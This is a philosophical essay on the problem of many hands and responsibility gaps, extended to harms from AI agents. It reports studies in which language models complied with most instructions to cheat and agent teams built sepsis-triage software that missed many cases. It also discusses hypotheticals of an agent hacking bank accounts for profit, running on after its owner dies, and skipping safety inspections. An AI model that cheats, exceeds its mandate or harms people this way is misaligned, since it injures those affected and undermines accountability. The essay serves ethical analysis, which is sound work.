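# Diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands for harms caused by AI agents

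## The problem of many hands in organisations

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article about government officials, and other writers have since applied it to engineering, health care, finance and computing. It now arises for AI agents (AI systems that take actions to pursue a goal, with limited human direction on how to do so), since one company may build the model, another may deploy the agent and someone else may give it its task. Thompson's theory is about organisations made up of people, where it is easiest to follow.

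*The Problem of Many Hands*, a lesson in a TU Delft online ethics course, describes a researcher who studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who uses the material to make outfits for firefighters, and a fourth person cleans the outfits. The material then turns out to be carcinogenic under certain conditions. Each of the four can say something true in their defence. The researcher made no clothing, the designer did not invent the material, the director did neither, and the cleaner made none of these decisions.

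Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that so many officials contribute to the modern state's policies, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Some later writers define the problem of many hands more narrowly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes a definition by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, who confine the problem to cases where the collective is responsible and no individual is. Braham and van Hees treat responsibility voids, outcomes for which no contributor individually counts as responsible, as one facet of Thompson's problem. Investigators can reduce the problem in Thompson's sense by finding out who did what, whereas the narrower problem exists only if a complete investigation would still find no individual responsible.

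Responsibility, accountability and liability are often used interchangeably, but they differ. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, takes responsibility to mean contributing to an outcome, and accountability to mean having to answer for it or being subject to sanctions for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm. In the firefighters' case, each could fall on a different party. A court might order the brigade to pay, the town council might summon the director to explain, and a designer who skipped a test might have done most of the damage. Thompson wants responsibility and accountability to coincide, partly out of fairness and partly because sanctions work poorly as incentives when they fall on people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible. He does not ask that liability coincide with responsibility. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem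 of Many Hands*, points out that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

### Blaming the top and blaming the group

The simplest answer to the problem is to hold the person at the top of the chain of authority responsible for whatever happens below. This is sometimes unfair, because the leader could not have prevented the harm. In politics, the more common problem is that accepting responsibility has few consequences for the leader. Thompson repeats the 1980 article's observation that officials who announce that they "accept full responsibility" look courageous and reassure the public that someone is in charge, and that the announcement often ends the debate before anyone has looked into what the other officials did.

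The collective answer is to hold the organisation itself responsible. No individual then takes unfair blame, and the organisation usually has the most money for compensation and the most power to reform itself. There is also a philosophical case for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for telling a corporate decision from a manager's personal one. This structure combines the acts of many employees into one act, done for the corporation's own reasons. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of a university department that had promised to supervise a student's dissertation. The two academics who had agreed to do it left, nobody who remained was willing to read the thesis, and the department broke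 its promise. The fault seems to belong to the department, which had no procedure for such a case.

Thompson objects on practical grounds to holding *only* organisations responsible. When an organisation takes the blame, individual members still bear many of the consequences and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms, so it still matters who did what. And if investigators stop at the organisation, they must treat all of its members as equally blameworthy or excuse them all, whatever each one did. In Feinberg's department, for example, they would overlook that somebody could have written the missing procedure. Thompson does not mind fining or condemning organisations, whether or not they are moral agents. He therefore disagrees less than it first appears with some defenders of corporate responsibility, such as the philosopher Philip Pettit, who would also blame individuals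 for harms that they could have refused to do.

### The two criteria and the excuses

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) sets out two conditions for individual responsibility. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. A person either meets the first condition or does not, but the second also allows for degrees, because ignorance and pressure can partly excuse someone.

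Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. A person whose act passes this test is one causal factor among many. Singling that person out as an important cause requires a further judgement, which depends largely on what their job required. In Thompson's example, an oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but investigators may still rightly name the executive as one of its most important causes if the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty.

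The but-for test works poorly in organisations because their members are replaceable. A member can often say truthfully, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and under the test, that member is then not responsible. The same reasoning excuses everyone else who could have done it, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adopts a revised test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act sufficient to produce that outcome been present.

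Suppose a product goes on sale if either of two managers approves it, and both do. Under the plain test, neither approval is a cause, since the other would have been enough. Under the repaired test, investigators set aside the second approval and ask whether the product would have gone on sale without the first. It would not have, so the first approval is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

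The repair does not work in every case. If a board of nine needs five votes to pass a motion and seven members vote in favour, no single vote is necessary or sufficient, so there is nothing to set aside. A looser idea, which Thompson mentions in a note, covers this case. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together bring about the harm. Any five of the seven votes form such a set, and each vote belongs to at least one, so all seven voters count as causes.

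Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Investigators may find no individual who caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", yet may easily find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials sometimes avoid learning things so that they can later deny knowing them, and sometimes they fail to look. Thompson requires only that an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, not that the executive could have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake. If a company rewards its crews for finishing fast, any competent manager should expect some of them to cut corners on safety. How much foresight to demand depends partly on how much is at stake.

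"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, did not choose his options either, but he still makes a decision. Thompson would have investigators work out which alternatives were realistically open to an official and judge the official against those. For example, regulators may have had to allow riskier drilling in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety in return.

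### Disasters without a culprit to match

Two sociologists have given reasons to doubt that this kind of inquiry will find much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow studied technologies such as nuclear and chemical plants, whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, which he called interactive complexity, and where one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in, which he called tight coupling. In such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Acting on what they could see, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Investigators tend to call this operator error, but Perrow thought the operators could not have known which combination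 of faults they were facing. He also thought the safety devices engineers add after an accident often make the next one harder to understand.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a case that is in some ways more troubling, because the people involved had the relevant facts. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though many people believed they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers had been finding damaged seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged that a margin of safety remained and accepted the risk through the official procedure. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.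 On the eve of the launch, some engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for delay, but they lacked the kind of data that NASA's standards required, and their managers overruled them.

The two books raise problems for both halves of Thompson's second condition. In Perrow's accidents, the ignorance is real and hard to call negligent. In Vaughan's case, nobody was compelled in any dramatic sense, but routine had made the danger look acceptable, and someone else with the same training in the same post would probably have seen it the same way. An investigator can find causes all along the chain but no fault anywhere that is proportionate to seven deaths.

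Thompson's approach can partly answer this. If officials need only foresee the *kind* of failure, then people who choose to build tightly coupled systems can foresee accidents, even if the operators on shift cannot. Perrow himself aimed much of his criticism at the elites who make that choice, and wanted them to abandon nuclear power. It is also harder for officials to plead ignorance of a pattern once investigators have described it. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from falling foam much as it had accepted damaged seals. Its managers had the Challenger inquiry to learn from. This answer is much weaker for the first disaster of a given kind.

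Thompson concedes that even after investigators have apportioned blame to everyone as far as they can, the harm is still larger than all the individual contributions added together. One could object that responsibility doesn't add up in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. When several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, each is fully responsible, and adding another person doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. This is a good argument against the idea that involving more people must reduce the blame each deserves, but it seems less useful for organisations, whose members do and know different things and mostly intend no harm. Holding a junior clerk fully responsible for the collapse of a bank would be the sort of unfairness that Thompson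 wants to avoid.

### Prospective design responsibility

Thompson's solution is to hold people responsible for the structure of the organisation. Many organisational disasters stem from bad structure, and people who had the knowledge and power to fix it, but did not, are responsible for the results. However, trying to identify those people in retrospect raises the same problem. Many people shape a structure over many years, some of them have left, and the people who knew of a defect may not be the ones who had the power to fix it.

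Thompson therefore proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. Investigators first establish what went wrong and separate individual errors from structural defects. The organisation, or the government above it, then names particular people as overseers, who must monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, it is clear who is to blame for leaving it unchanged, even if many hands produced the disaster itself. Thompson insists on creating new offices for this purpose because he thinks adding the duty to existing jobs would not be enough.

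Identifying who was responsible for a past failure matters even when nobody wants to punish anyone. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commission reported a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared". As Thompson complains, readers could not tell from this who had failed to share it, so they could not tell which office needed redesigning.

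Thompson argues that overseers need independence, so that they do not act under compulsion, and knowledge, so that they do not act in ignorance. He derives both requirements from the conditions for individual responsibility.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped from the Macondo well. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton cemented the well. A commission appointed by President Obama traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by all three companies.

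Thompson's summary of those mistakes gives enough detail to apply the criteria. BP's managers let engineers use riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws. Supervisors ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail. This equipment included the blowout preventer, which is meant to seal a well in an emergency. Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught the faults. If any one of these safeguards could have stopped the blowout on its own, every lapse was necessary for it, and the ordinary but-for test is enough. If some of the lapses would have sufficed without the others, the repaired test still counts them as causes, so in neither case can a company excuse itself by blaming the other two.

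Ignorance is a weak excuse here, since people had known of the cement's flaws and had received the warnings about the equipment. Compulsion is little better as an excuse. The commission found that many of the risky decisions saved the companies significant time and money, which gave them a motive for taking the risks and suggests that slower, more expensive alternatives were available. Workers on the rig also did not know who was in charge at the time of the explosion. That may partly excuse the crew, but it counts against whoever should have settled the question beforehand.

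The inquiry therefore assigns responsibility for much of the harm, but not all of it. Thompson doubted that the total legal liability would ever match the damage. He also thought that officials at the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, might be as responsible as many people at BP. They had granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations, and some of their superiors received perks from the industry and later took jobs in it. The agency also had an underlying design flaw, since it had to both promote offshore drilling and police it. Thompson expected promotion to take priority even among honest staff. Other agencies shared the oversight, and none had overall authority.

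The government applied part of the remedy in 2010, when it split the agency into a bureau for leasing, a bureau for safety and enforcement, and an office for revenue. In July 2026 it reversed much of this. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order recombining the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists objected that this undid a key reform made after the spill. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* lists better coordination and less duplicated work among the reasons for the merger. Those are fair complaints about split agencies, and the new bureau is too recent for its safety record to settle the dispute. But the merger does show a weakness in Thompson's remedy, since an oversight structure lasts only as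 long as the people with power over it want to keep it.

### Overseers as more hands

Duplication is also the obvious objection to Thompson's remedy, since it adds more people to a problem caused by having too many involved. Thompson acknowledges the irony, but replies that the new people would only do oversight and would have no conflicting mission or interest, so it would be clear who was responsible if oversight failed. He prefers to place overseers side by side, with rules about which one takes priority in a dispute. A hierarchy of overseers tends to duplicate work at each level, and it has no natural stopping point because each level could need another to oversee it.

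Thompson thinks a stacked design can sometimes avoid these problems. His example comes from the financial crisis that began in 2007. Before the crisis, credit rating agencies had given their highest ratings to some very risky mortgage securities, and the banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies. The US Senate adopted a proposal, later dropped from the final law, for an independent board to assign an agency to each new issue of such securities. The board would not duplicate the agencies' work, because it would not rate anything itself. The proposal deals less well with the regress, because in Thompson's version the Securities and Exchange Commission would appoint and oversee the board.

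A harder problem is that Thompson's two requirements for overseers conflict. People learn how an organisation is likely to fail mostly by working inside it and from friends who still do. The people who best understand offshore drilling share a background with those they regulate, and tend to see the world as the industry does even if they never want a job there. Some do take industry jobs. *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Matt Giacona, the acting director of the newly merged bureau, was about to join Halliburton, one of the three companies whose mistakes the Deepwater Horizon commission had listed. Thompson had warned that officials hoping for industry jobs are less likely to judge independently, though the move does not show that Giacona favoured anyone while in office.

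Thompson's partial answer is a citizens' advisory council to work alongside the expert regulators, an idea the commission had also briefly proposed. In one design that Thompson cites, the council would have 10 to 20 members, including people directly affected by the work and ordinary residents of the area. Officials could attend but not vote. Such a council would be more willing to challenge the experts but less able to tell when they were wrong. Under the same design, it would also get its professional staff from the government.

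## Diffusion of responsibility, responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

Discussions of harm caused by AI often treat four problems with different causes as one. Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect in which people feel less responsible, and do less, when others could also act. For example, ten engineers receive the same automated warning, and each expects another to look into it. In a responsibility void, no contributor counts as responsible. Two teams might each make a sensible change to a program, with no way of knowing about the other's change, and the two changes together might delete a customer's records. A responsibility gap arises when no human could foresee or control the harm, such as the losses from a trading system that learns a strategy nobody had imagined. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A clerk who has ten seconds to check each of an AI system's decisions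 may lose her job over the one bad decision she missed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone".

Diffusion of responsibility does not excuse anyone. All ten engineers could have opened the warning, so all ten may be at fault by Thompson's criteria, whereas nobody would be at fault in a responsibility void or gap.

### Bystanders

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from a staged emergency. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) wanted to explain why nobody had helped Kitty Genovese, whose murder in New York was reportedly witnessed by 38 neighbours, though later researchers have questioned that account. Their subjects, mostly women studying at New York University, each sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what they thought were other students but were actually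 recordings. One recording was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so subjects could not find out what the others were doing. Some subjects believed that they alone had heard him, and others believed that one or four more people had.

| Bystanders, including the subject | Subjects | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average response time | Chance that at least one bystander would have reported it by then |
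|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula. If each of *n* bystanders has a probability *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the time the victim's voice cut out, his chance of having been helped was about the same however many people had heard him, but help would have come later from a larger group. After 45 seconds, that chance was about 50% with a lone bystander and zero with a group of five.

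The experiment measured what people did, but what they felt is less clear. Subjects in the larger groups said afterwards that they knew others were listening but that this had made no difference to them. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that responsibility and potential blame both seem smaller when others share them. They also suggested that a bystander may assume somebody is already helping, and a bystander who assumes this need not feel less responsible.

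Later research supports the bystander effect but suggests it is fairly modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the bystanders were not strangers and in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those sooner.

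Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Most bystanders therefore did nothing, though some may have seen that others were already dealing with it. The footage cannot show whether the same people would have been more likely to act if they had been alone, so it does not contradict the laboratory results. It does show that victims can usually get help even if each person is less likely to act when others are present.

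### Delegating to machines

People can also distance themselves from an act by having a machine do it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people were more willing to cheat when they did not have to state the lie explicitly. Participants rolled a die and earned between one cent for reporting a one and six cents for reporting a six. When they reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. Other participants had to leave the reporting to a simple program. Of those who told it exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. Of those who trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, about 50% chose the honest set. Of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

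The dial's design may explain part of this fall. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported totals, but neither check removes the imbalance between honest and dishonest settings.

It is also unclear how much the *machine* mattered. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. In a second task, declaring income for tax, the difference was only about two percentage points. The agents themselves differed much more. Across the two tasks, humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the language models with roughly 60% to 95%. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current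 ones may behave differently. But the comparison suggests that a business loses an easily overlooked safeguard when it replaces a human subordinate, who can refuse, with a more obedient machine. Köbis and colleagues also asked about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something like diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. They asked five Anthropic models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set one goal for catching cases and another for saving money, and no program could meet both. The researchers compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage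 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With two less capable models, the difference was about five points or less. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five, so more capable models do not seem to show consistently larger differences.

Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system nor having the agents review one another's work eliminated the difference. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give the team a written safety specification. This resembles Thompson's preference for named overseers. However, each coder had received only one part of the job, so some of the failure may have come from following instructions closely or lacking an overview, which in people would look more like ignorance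 than diffusion of responsibility.

None of these results shows how engineers inside a company behave. The subjects in the seizure experiment were strangers with minutes to respond to someone in obvious distress, and Köbis's participants were playing for cents. Engineers know one another, have assigned duties and may spend months discussing a harm that nobody has suffered yet. Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect is weaker when bystanders know one another and stronger when the danger is less obvious, so it could be weaker or stronger among engineers. The street footage offers little reassurance, because one person can often calm a fight but one engineer usually cannot stop a launch, as the Challenger case showed.

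### Voids and fragmented responsibility

Even if everyone acts conscientiously, there may be an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person could act intentionally, causally contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. In their example of such a void, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and they choose differently. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because the other venue was just as likely to be wrong. One could object that they should have settled the place beforehand. This objection moves the responsibility to an earlier decision, which matters a good deal for AI.

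Committees can also produce responsibility voids, according to Philip Pettit. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a product is safe, legal and secure, and the company will release it if a majority says yes to each question. One reviewer thinks it unsafe, another thinks it illegal and the third thinks it insecure. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a product that all three reviewers would have rejected. Pettit thinks that none of them can be held responsible. According to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), he also worries that groups could deliberately organize themselves to produce such results. But anyone who did so would be responsible for the arrangement, and a reviewer who foresaw the problem could have objected to the procedure.

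Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's vote is tied between Ben and Alice, who both study social choice theory, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice's supporter is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. Charlie's supporter is partly responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of decision procedures in which no one person can force every outcome, the only way to rule out voids is to allow fragmentation. An organisation that shares its decisions should therefore expect fragmentation at best. This seems tolerable because an investigator can still ask who was responsible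 for each feature, much as Thompson recommends describing outcomes narrowly.

Whether a void exists can depend on the test for responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a stricter one, on which people are responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever anyone else did. In one of their examples, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories each dump 20 kilograms at the same time. Neither could have saved the fish alone, so neither is responsible on this test. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap and note that writers use "gap" and "void" interchangeably, but it is a void, since both factories know exactly what the pollutant will do. On Braham and van Hees's test, both factories are responsible, because each could have avoided contributing. That verdict seems better, because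 the stricter test accepts the excuse Thompson was trying to rule out, that the fish would have died anyway.

Jiang and Naumov recover some responsibility through another concept, second-order responsibility. If a conference organiser assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If the organiser never assigned the paper, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the organiser is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. They also prove that when people act one after another, once each and knowing what the others did before them, somebody is always responsible, at some level, for a violation.

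### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed measuring responsibility by degree, whereas everything so far treats it as something a person either has or lacks. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person alone. In a vote, *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make the person's own vote decisive.

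Suppose a committee of eleven passes a motion by 11 votes to 0. One member's vote is decisive only if the other ten split evenly, so five of them must change sides. Here *k* is 5, and each member scores 1/6. If the motion passes by 6 votes to 5, every vote in the majority is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those six members scores 1. The five who voted against it score 0.

The scores add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so on this measure, as on Zimmerman's view, responsibility is not a fixed quantity. A person's score falls only when other people's contributions make theirs less necessary. If the committee's rules had required all eleven members to agree, each would have scored 1. Similarly, if a company requires ten managers to sign off on a product, each scores 1 rather than 1/10, because each could have stopped it. In the river example, each factory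 scores 1/2.

The measure may not capture blame. A committee member who votes for a fraudulent scheme does not seem less blameworthy because everybody else voted for it too. Chockler and Halpern partly allow for this by defining blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but since none of them knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This definition accounts for ignorance, but it does not solve the problem of the fraudulent committee, whose members might all expect a unanimous vote.

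People do seem to attribute less of a harm to each contributor when there are more contributors. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about a user who tells an AI system to make money and a system that then hacks into bank accounts. On average, participants rated how far the user caused the losses at 51 out of 100. Other participants read a version with two AI components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. They rated the user at 25, although the user had done the same thing and nobody had told them that the ratings must add up to a fixed total. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the split should not change the user's degree of responsibility as long as every part of the chain is necessary. If juries or managers judge as these participants did, a company might reduce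 the blame on one party merely by describing its system as having more parts.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines pose a different problem, which would exist even if only one person were involved. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if the person can know how it will behave and has control over it.
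2. The maker or the operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition. If the machine does not work as the manual describes, the maker answers for it, and if the operator ignores the manual, the operator does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it gains experience. The maker cannot predict what it will do after the sale, and the operator cannot predict or correct it at the time.
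4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that it cannot always hold someone responsible for what they do.

The third premise needs some adjustment for current AI agents. Developers usually train the underlying model before release and then leave it fixed, which gives them time to test it. But nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and no set of tests covers every situation an agent might encounter, so developers still cannot predict every action.

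The main reply to the first premise is that people who knowingly release an unpredictable system can be held responsible for releasing it, just as a person who keeps a tiger can be held responsible for keeping it without being able to predict which visitor it will bite. They need not have foreseen the particular harm if they could foresee harm of that kind, which is all Thompson requires of an executive. Ordinary people seem to accept something like this. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants rated the developer as about as much a cause of the losses as the AI system.

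I think the reply succeeds against the claim that nobody is responsible for anything a learning machine does, but it leaves two difficulties.

If a developer tests a system carefully and takes a risk worth taking, someone may still be harmed without anyone being at fault, just as a well-tested medicine can have a rare side effect. This gap in blame is real, but it is not unique to machines. Releasing an AI agent is also rarely one person's choice. Researchers, managers, deployers and users each make part of the decision, so tracing responsibility back to it often turns a responsibility gap back into a problem of many hands.

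*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a case that looks harder, in which an agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. The owner may well have been responsible for setting it up to run indefinitely, but can no longer answer for it. The case lacks accountability, and perhaps anyone to pay compensation, more than it lacks responsibility.

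### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island, where the operators took the blame, and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude because of the automation, which accounts that stop at pilot error leave out.

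In a later example, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but the problem is that she alone was held criminally responsible.

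Experiments suggest that observers may contribute to misplaced blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake over a loan. The descriptions left unclear which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second human. They did this even when asked to imagine being the human. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI system as less autonomous and so looking to the human for the real decision. The studies were not preregistered, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame in an imagined scenario. Even so, the results count against the idea that people always use an AI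 teammate to feel less responsible.

The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues also appear to conflict with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants gave the AI system an average of 78 points for blame and the user only 45 when the system had chosen to hack the accounts. When the user had ordered the hack, the ratings reversed, to 87 for the user and 47 for the system. The findings probably differ because Carro and Lagnado told participants who had decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not. Without that information, participants tended to blame the human more. After a real accident, the public often does not know at first who decided what, and the company holds the records that could show what the system did.

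## How AI agents multiply contributors and delay harm

It was hard to hold anyone accountable for harm done by computers long before AI agents existed. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four barriers. The first is the problem of many hands, since teams write software and companies then combine it with other companies' code and hardware. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. The third is blaming the computer itself, which spares people from asking who built it or relied on it. The fourth is that software companies claim full ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The errors were in the software, and the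 manufacturer had also removed the mechanical locks that protected patients on earlier models.

An AI agent can cause harm while working much as its makers intended, by choosing a way to reach its goal that none of them had considered. Unlike harm from a bug, this harm may not result from a mistake in something a person wrote.

### Four characteristics of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made an early case for preparing for such harms. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

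- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

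A search engine has little agency. A researcher who uses one for a literature review must still choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system can do all of these steps when given only the topic.

Chan and colleagues expected such systems to cause more systemic and delayed harms, which pervade a society and take time to appear. They cite evidence from 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant would struggle to prove that the algorithm raised her own rent, because her landlord, like every other landlord who used it, can say that rents were rising anyway. Thompson's looser test of causation might count all these landlords as contributors, but it would not show how much of her rent was due to the algorithm.

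However, the example is more about scale than agency. A pricing program does not need to plan far ahead, and a landlord may be free to ignore its suggestion. Chan and colleagues accept that many systemic harms come from systems that nobody trained to act over long periods. They argue that long-term planning is a further concern because a system that plans may find it useful to change what people want or believe.

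They also insist that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system. They use the word to counter the view that developers fully control what they build, and compare the humans behind a system to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison supports only part of their claim. An employer who checked references and supervised properly has not hired negligently, so the comparison leaves open who is responsible when everyone behind an agent took reasonable care. It also leaves open which humans are responsible when there are several.

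Chan and colleagues propose studying systems before wide deployment, barring systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as finance and health care, tracking the use of computing power, and creating a regulator that would approve algorithms much as the US government approves drugs. These measures might prevent harm, but the paper offers no scheme for dividing liability once harm has happened.

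### What agency does to the criteria

Each characteristic makes it harder to establish one of the conditions for individual responsibility. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to keep a block of flats within its maintenance budget. Every month, the agent postpones the boiler inspection by another month. In the second winter, a boiler leaks carbon monoxide and a tenant falls ill.

When an instruction is vague, people are less able to foresee the particular steps an agent will take, though they have more reason to expect that one of them will be bad. The landlord never mentioned boilers and did not know about the inspections, and the company that sold her the agent knew even less about her building. But Thompson asks only whether people could foresee the *kind* of failure, and anyone who tells an agent to save money without saying what it must protect should expect it to cut something important.

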